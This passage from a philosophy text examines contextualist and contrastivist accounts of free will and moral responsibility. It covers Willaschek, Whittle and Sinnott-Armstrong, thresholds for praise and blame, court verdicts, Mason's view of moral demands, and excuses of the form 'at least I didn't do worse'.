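Another example is harder for contextualists. Carl, a 22-year-old gang member, puts a man in hospital after the man exchanges glances with Carl's girlfriend. The judge sentences Carl to three years and says he was free to leave the bar. His social worker says he wasn't, because he grew up with violence and has no other way to deal with his emotions. If both speak truly, each in a different context, they don't disagree about whether he was free. Yet they might well disagree about whether his upbringing should have reduced his sentence. To settle that, we have to decide which barriers excuse people, and knowing that the meaning of "free" shifts with context doesn't help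 us decide.

Willaschek wants to avoid saying that the same act is free in one context and unfree in another. He therefore treats contexts as stable social practices, like giving scientific explanations or holding people responsible, and not as stages in a conversation. Only the practice of holding people responsible determines which causes matter for free will. A neuroscientist who traces Carl's punch to earlier events in his brain is taking part in a different practice, so her explanation doesn't show that he was unfree. This answers Feldman's worry about arbitrary shifts, but it doesn't settle Carl's case, because the judge and the social worker are both asking whether to hold him responsible. Willaschek says he isn't trying to convince incompatibilists.

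Ann Whittle has developed a fuller contextualist theory. In an earlier article, she used a contextualist account of causation to defend a single causal condition on responsibility for acts, omissions and their consequences. Her 2021 book starts instead from the word "can". Vetter (2022), in *Freedom & Responsibility in Context, by Ann Whittle*, illustrates how the truth of "can" claims depends on context with a trombonist stranded on a desert island. She can truly say "I can play the trombone", given her training, and also "I can't play the trombone", given that there isn't one on the island.

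Contrastivists can accept this and treat the question of whether Jones could have spared Smith in the same way. If a speaker says which facts she is holding fixed, people in other conversations can assess her claim. A contextualist and a contrastivist may therefore agree about every fully stated claim about Jones, and disagree only about how to interpret "he could have spared him" when nobody says which facts the speaker is holding fixed.

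Whittle next argues that "responsible" is context-sensitive because "can" is. On her view, responsibility requires what she calls robust control, and any account of robust control has to mention abilities to do otherwise. Vetter doubts that the context-sensitivity of "can" carries over to "responsible". Suppose geneticists define gene X as the part of the human genome that is typically responsible for being tall. "Tall" is context-sensitive, but the geneticists are looking for the same gene whatever standard of height someone else has in mind.

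Whittle defines robust control in a similar way, as the relation that *typically* holds when agents can do otherwise and act under their own steam. The word "typically" allows her to say that Jones has robust control even though Black has removed his alternatives. But if control is an underlying relation that can exist without the abilities that usually accompany it, it may stay the same when the meaning of "able" shifts. The qualification that allows her to deal with Frankfurt's cases therefore weakens her argument that responsibility depends on the speaker's context.

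## Moving from contrastive verdicts to blame, praise and advice

People who ask for moral advice or are deciding whether to blame someone usually want a plain answer. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a potential donor who asks, "Should I donate $1,000?" As a relevance sceptic, he suspends judgement on that question and can tell her only that she should give $1,000 rather than $100, and that she should not give $1,000 rather than $10,000. He admits that she will probably be disappointed.

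He defends such verdicts in three ways. They are true, and people dispute them less than a simple yes or no. They show where giving $1,000 falls on a scale from the best option to the worst. They also help us keep our anger, guilt and praise in proportion to how good or bad an act was.

### What the donor learns

Suppose the donor is a millionaire, and one friend calls her $1,000 gift generous while another calls it stingy. Both friends will probably accept Sinnott-Armstrong's two verdicts, but only because those verdicts leave out what they were arguing about. Still, the friends have learned that they disagree about how much to expect of a millionaire, not about whether larger gifts do more good.

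The scale helps the donor more. McElwee (2022), in *Right and Wrong*, compares a ranking of acts with a consumer magazine. A magazine that named only the best hi-fi would be little use to a reader who can't afford it and wants to know which is next best. Likewise, a ranking can show a donor who can't bring herself to give $10,000 that giving $5,000 is better than giving $1,000. If Sinnott-Armstrong had only answered "yes", the donor might have stopped at $1,000.

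But the ranking doesn't tell her where she may stop. If she asks about giving $10,000, he can reply that she should give $20,000 rather than $10,000, and so on until a larger gift would no longer do more good. She may already know that giving away most of her money would be best, but she wants to know how much she can keep without doing anything wrong.

Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, accepts that a theory that only ranks acts can guide us to an extent, but argues that it guides us less well without "ought". Norcross (2020), in *Morality by degrees*, grants that many people find simple commands easier to follow than reasons of varying strength. An adviser might therefore tell everyone to give a tenth of their income because that advice raises the most money. That would be a good reason to give the advice, but it wouldn't show that someone who gives a twentieth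 has done wrong.

### Proportion needs a starting point

Sinnott-Armstrong says that we may be angrier with a millionaire who gives $1,000 than with an otherwise similar one who gives $10,000, and should praise her less. We should be less angry with the $1,000 donor than with one who gives $100, and praise her more. This fits what *Situational dependence and blame's arrow* (2024) calls the Proportionality Norm, that blame should be proportionate to how blameworthy the person is.

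But we can rank the three millionaires correctly without knowing whether any of them deserves blame. Suppose we praise people who give more than a certain amount and blame those who give less, and react more strongly the further a gift is from that amount.

| Gift | Line at $50 | Line at $500 | Line at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Slight praise | Blame | Strong blame |
| $1,000 | Praise | Praise | Blame |
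| $10,000 | Strong praise | Strong praise | Praise |

The order is the same in all three columns, but the woman who gives $1,000 gets praise in two and blame in the third. Contrastive verdicts about the gifts don't determine which column to use.

Sinnott-Armstrong could say that the donor deserves some anger for giving $1,000 rather than $10,000, and some praise for giving $1,000 rather than $100. That sounds reasonable in her case. But if doing better than some worse alternative always earned praise, the defence lawyer's client would deserve a little praise for killing three people when he could have killed five. He deserves none, and the natural explanation is that killing three people falls far below the threshold for praise.

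Ordinary reactions do seem to have a starting point of this kind, which Bostyn and Knobe (2020) call the neutral point. We praise people for answering emails quickly and blame them for answering late, so some reply time in between must earn neither. In an experiment by Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (*Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, 2024), participants took words like "honest" and "friendly" to convey little or no praise when the person had only done what others expected, but much more when the person had exceeded expectations. The starting point also varies with a person's role. *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* (Anderson et al., 2024) suggests that saving a life is more likely to seem beyond the call of duty if an engineer does it than if a physician does.

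McElwee notices that we call some acts "more wrong" than others but don't call permissible acts "more right". He explains this by saying that wrong acts deserve blame, which can be mild or severe, whereas not deserving blame has no degrees. The line between wrong and permissible acts can be fuzzy. A moderately affluent person clearly does enough if she gives away half her income and too little if she gives a pittance, but even after careful thought we may be unsure whether 8% is enough.

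A contrastivist can accept all this by treating the line as one more alternative. Saying that the donor is to blame then means that she did worse than the least we could fairly demand of her. This turns a contrastive verdict into a plain one, but somebody has to decide what we could fairly demand. A relevance sceptic suspends judgement about such questions, so he can say that we should be angrier with one millionaire than another, but he can't say whether we should be angry with either.

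We also need to know what praise and blame should be proportional to. Pruss (2025), in *A praise-blame asymmetry*, points out that we praise benefactors in proportion to what they sacrifice, but don't blame wrongdoers in proportion to what they gain. If anything, we blame them more when they gain very little. A cleaner who gives $1,000 therefore deserves more praise than a millionaire who does, though both gifts do the same good. Sinnott-Armstrong avoids this problem by comparing only similar millionaires. The formula used for the driver at gunpoint already handles blame correctly, because it reduces blame the more the agent would lose by choosing the better alternative.

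### Convicting or acquitting

A criminal court can't find a defendant guilty relative to one alternative and innocent relative to another. Scottish juries used to have a third verdict, "not proven", but it concerned the strength of the evidence, so it wouldn't have helped a contrastivist. The Scottish Government's *The not proven verdict and related reforms* confirms its abolition in new criminal trials from 1 January 2026. Jurors must now choose between guilty and not guilty, and at least two-thirds must agree to convict, as the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains.

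A charge usually comes with its own comparison, which helps. Suppose a prosecutor charges the driver with helping the gunman escape and, separately, with driving dangerously through a crowd. The jury could accept the threat as a defence to the first charge but not the second, since the gunman would have let the driver take the empty street. Its two plain verdicts would then match the contrastive ones. If the jury convicts him of dangerous driving, the judge has to choose one sentence rather than another, and can consider how much more dangerous the crowded street was than the empty one.

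This works because the law has already fixed how carefully people must drive. A relevance sceptic on the jury could apply that standard without deciding whether it is the right one. If someone asked him whether the state should punish the driver at all, he could say that punishing dangerous drivers has better results than letting them go.

But results are a poor guide to who is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories that justify blame by its benefits can, in exceptional cases, support treating people as blameworthy when we know they are innocent. If convicting an innocent man would prevent a riot, convicting him rather than nobody may have better results. Most of us would still say the court has to acquit him because he didn't commit the crime.

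### Demands and the quality of the will

In *Degrees and Demands*, Mason (2025) argues that blame depends on moral demands as well as on which options are better. She argues against Norcross, who holds that there is no fact about what morality requires beyond how good each option is compared with the others.

Mason imagines a doctor who tells a patient that an operation offers a 90% chance of long-term survival, that without it he will almost certainly die within a year, and that the choice is his. This is the right thing to say to an adult, who has authority over his own life. In a second case, the patient is an unconscious child, and an operation will almost certainly save her. If her parents refuse, the doctor will overrule them. There are strong reasons to operate in both cases, but Mason thinks that only in the child's case do the reasons "command". She holds that people are to blame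 only for ignoring reasons that command. On her view, someone who eats cornflakes when he could have had a gourmet meal has ignored a reason, but he isn't to blame.

Mason also connects blame with the quality of a person's will, which includes the person's intentions. In Frank Jackson's example, a doctor has three drugs. One will relieve the patient's symptoms, one will cure him and one will kill him, but she can't tell the last two apart. She prescribes the first. The result is worse than if she had prescribed the cure, but nobody should blame her.

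A contrastivist can deal with part of this by comparing expected results. If a cure is worth 100, relief 60 and death 0, picking one of the two unknown drugs is worth only 50 on average, so the doctor did better by prescribing the safe drug than by gambling. But suppose she ignored the danger to the patient and prescribed it only because its manufacturer pays her. Our opinion of her changes, even though the expected results are the same. As P. F. Strawson observed, we resent someone who injures us out of contempt far more than someone who causes the same injury by accident.

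All of this is compatible with blame being contrastive. Mason accepts that demands come in degrees, since a parent who says "you must do your homework" means it less forcefully than "you must not accept friend requests from strangers". Demands can also be contrastive, like the murderer's duty to freeze his victim rather than burn her if she would prefer that. The quality of someone's will can involve a comparison too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strabbing holds that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer "could have acted with a better quality of will".

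Mason's objection therefore applies to Sinnott-Armstrong because he ranks options by their consequences, not because he is a contrastivist. Someone who ranks options differently, or who treats some contrastive claims as demands, can accept most of what Mason says.

Norcross replies that we can compare blaming practices by their results. A society that blames people for letting children die, but not for eating cornflakes, is probably better off than one that treats the two alike. A law that allows doctors to overrule the parents is far better than one that doesn't. He suspects that when Mason says some reasons command, she may only be noticing that some are much stronger than others. He also denies that his view makes us indifferent to wrongdoing, because calling a choice vastly worse than an alternative already censures it.

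He is wary of relying on our sense of when blame is fitting, because religions, rulers and corporations have so much influence over it. That is a good reason to doubt some of our standards. People have blamed women for having children outside marriage, for example, and were no doubt sure that the blame was fitting.

However, whether a practice is useful and whether someone deserves blame seem to be different questions. McElwee separates feeling blame from expressing it. Reproaching a mafia boss might get you killed, so you have an excellent reason not to do it, but he is no less blameworthy. Norcross can answer that the general practice of blaming gangsters has good results even if this reproach doesn't. Cases where the practice itself does harm are harder for him. Suppose that blaming parents for accidents made them so anxious that more accidents happened. We might then have good reason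 to stop, but a father who left his toddler beside a pool to watch television would still be to blame.

Norcross also suggests that a consequentialist can identify bad traits, such as callous indifference to suffering, and extend blame from those traits to the acts that typically come from them. This deals better with the father, because it at least directs our attention to how much he cared about his child. It also brings Norcross close to Mason, and he allows that he may be talking about demands in her sense, so long as they don't involve blameworthiness beyond what he has described.

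### "At least I didn't do worse"

If every act is better than some alternative, contrastive verdicts may seem to offer everyone an excuse. Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024) argue in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency* that people imagine better alternatives when they want to condemn an act and worse ones when they want to condone it. For example, Americans felt less outraged about US soldiers' abuse of Iraqi prisoners after researchers prompted them to imagine whether Saddam Hussein would have done worse.

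People do the same with their own conduct. *Inventing racist roads not taken* (Effron, Miller and Monin, 2012) reports six experiments on how people use misdeeds they could have committed but didn't. White students felt freer to express views that might seem prejudiced after they had passed up a chance to accuse an obviously innocent Black suspect. Those who expected that they would later appear racist also exaggerated how many chances to make racist decisions they had passed up.

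Suppose a builder charges a client £3,000 for copper pipes and fits plastic ones worth £1,200. She complains that he has cheated her out of £1,800. "At least I didn't take £5,000, as some builders would have," he says.

His answer fails because it addresses a different comparison from hers. She is complaining that he overcharged her by £1,800 rather than charging the right price, and he has defended overcharging her by £1,800 rather than £5,000. What he says may be true, but it doesn't excuse what she is complaining about. If he had believed that the pipes were copper, that might have been an excuse, because it would suggest that he hadn't meant to cheat her. His answer would be good only if she had accused him of taking as much as he could.

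Sometimes "I could have done worse" is a proper defence. If the driver had taken the empty street, he could have said that he chose the safest route, and that the only safer option for the public was to refuse and be shot. The builder lacks this defence because he could have charged less. So before we reject the defence, we have to check whether the person had a better option that we could fairly expect him to take.

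Making people state their comparisons doesn't fully solve the problem. In the study about Iraq, the comparison with Saddam Hussein was explicit, and it still reduced people's outrage. Effron and colleagues propose encouraging people to imagine both better and worse alternatives before they judge. In a dispute, it might also help to let the person complaining choose the comparison, and to require the other person to answer that one first. The builder would then have to talk about the right price. But his client could abuse the rule too, by complaining that he charged her for the pipes rather than giving them to her. He could fairly reply that she had no right to free pipes.
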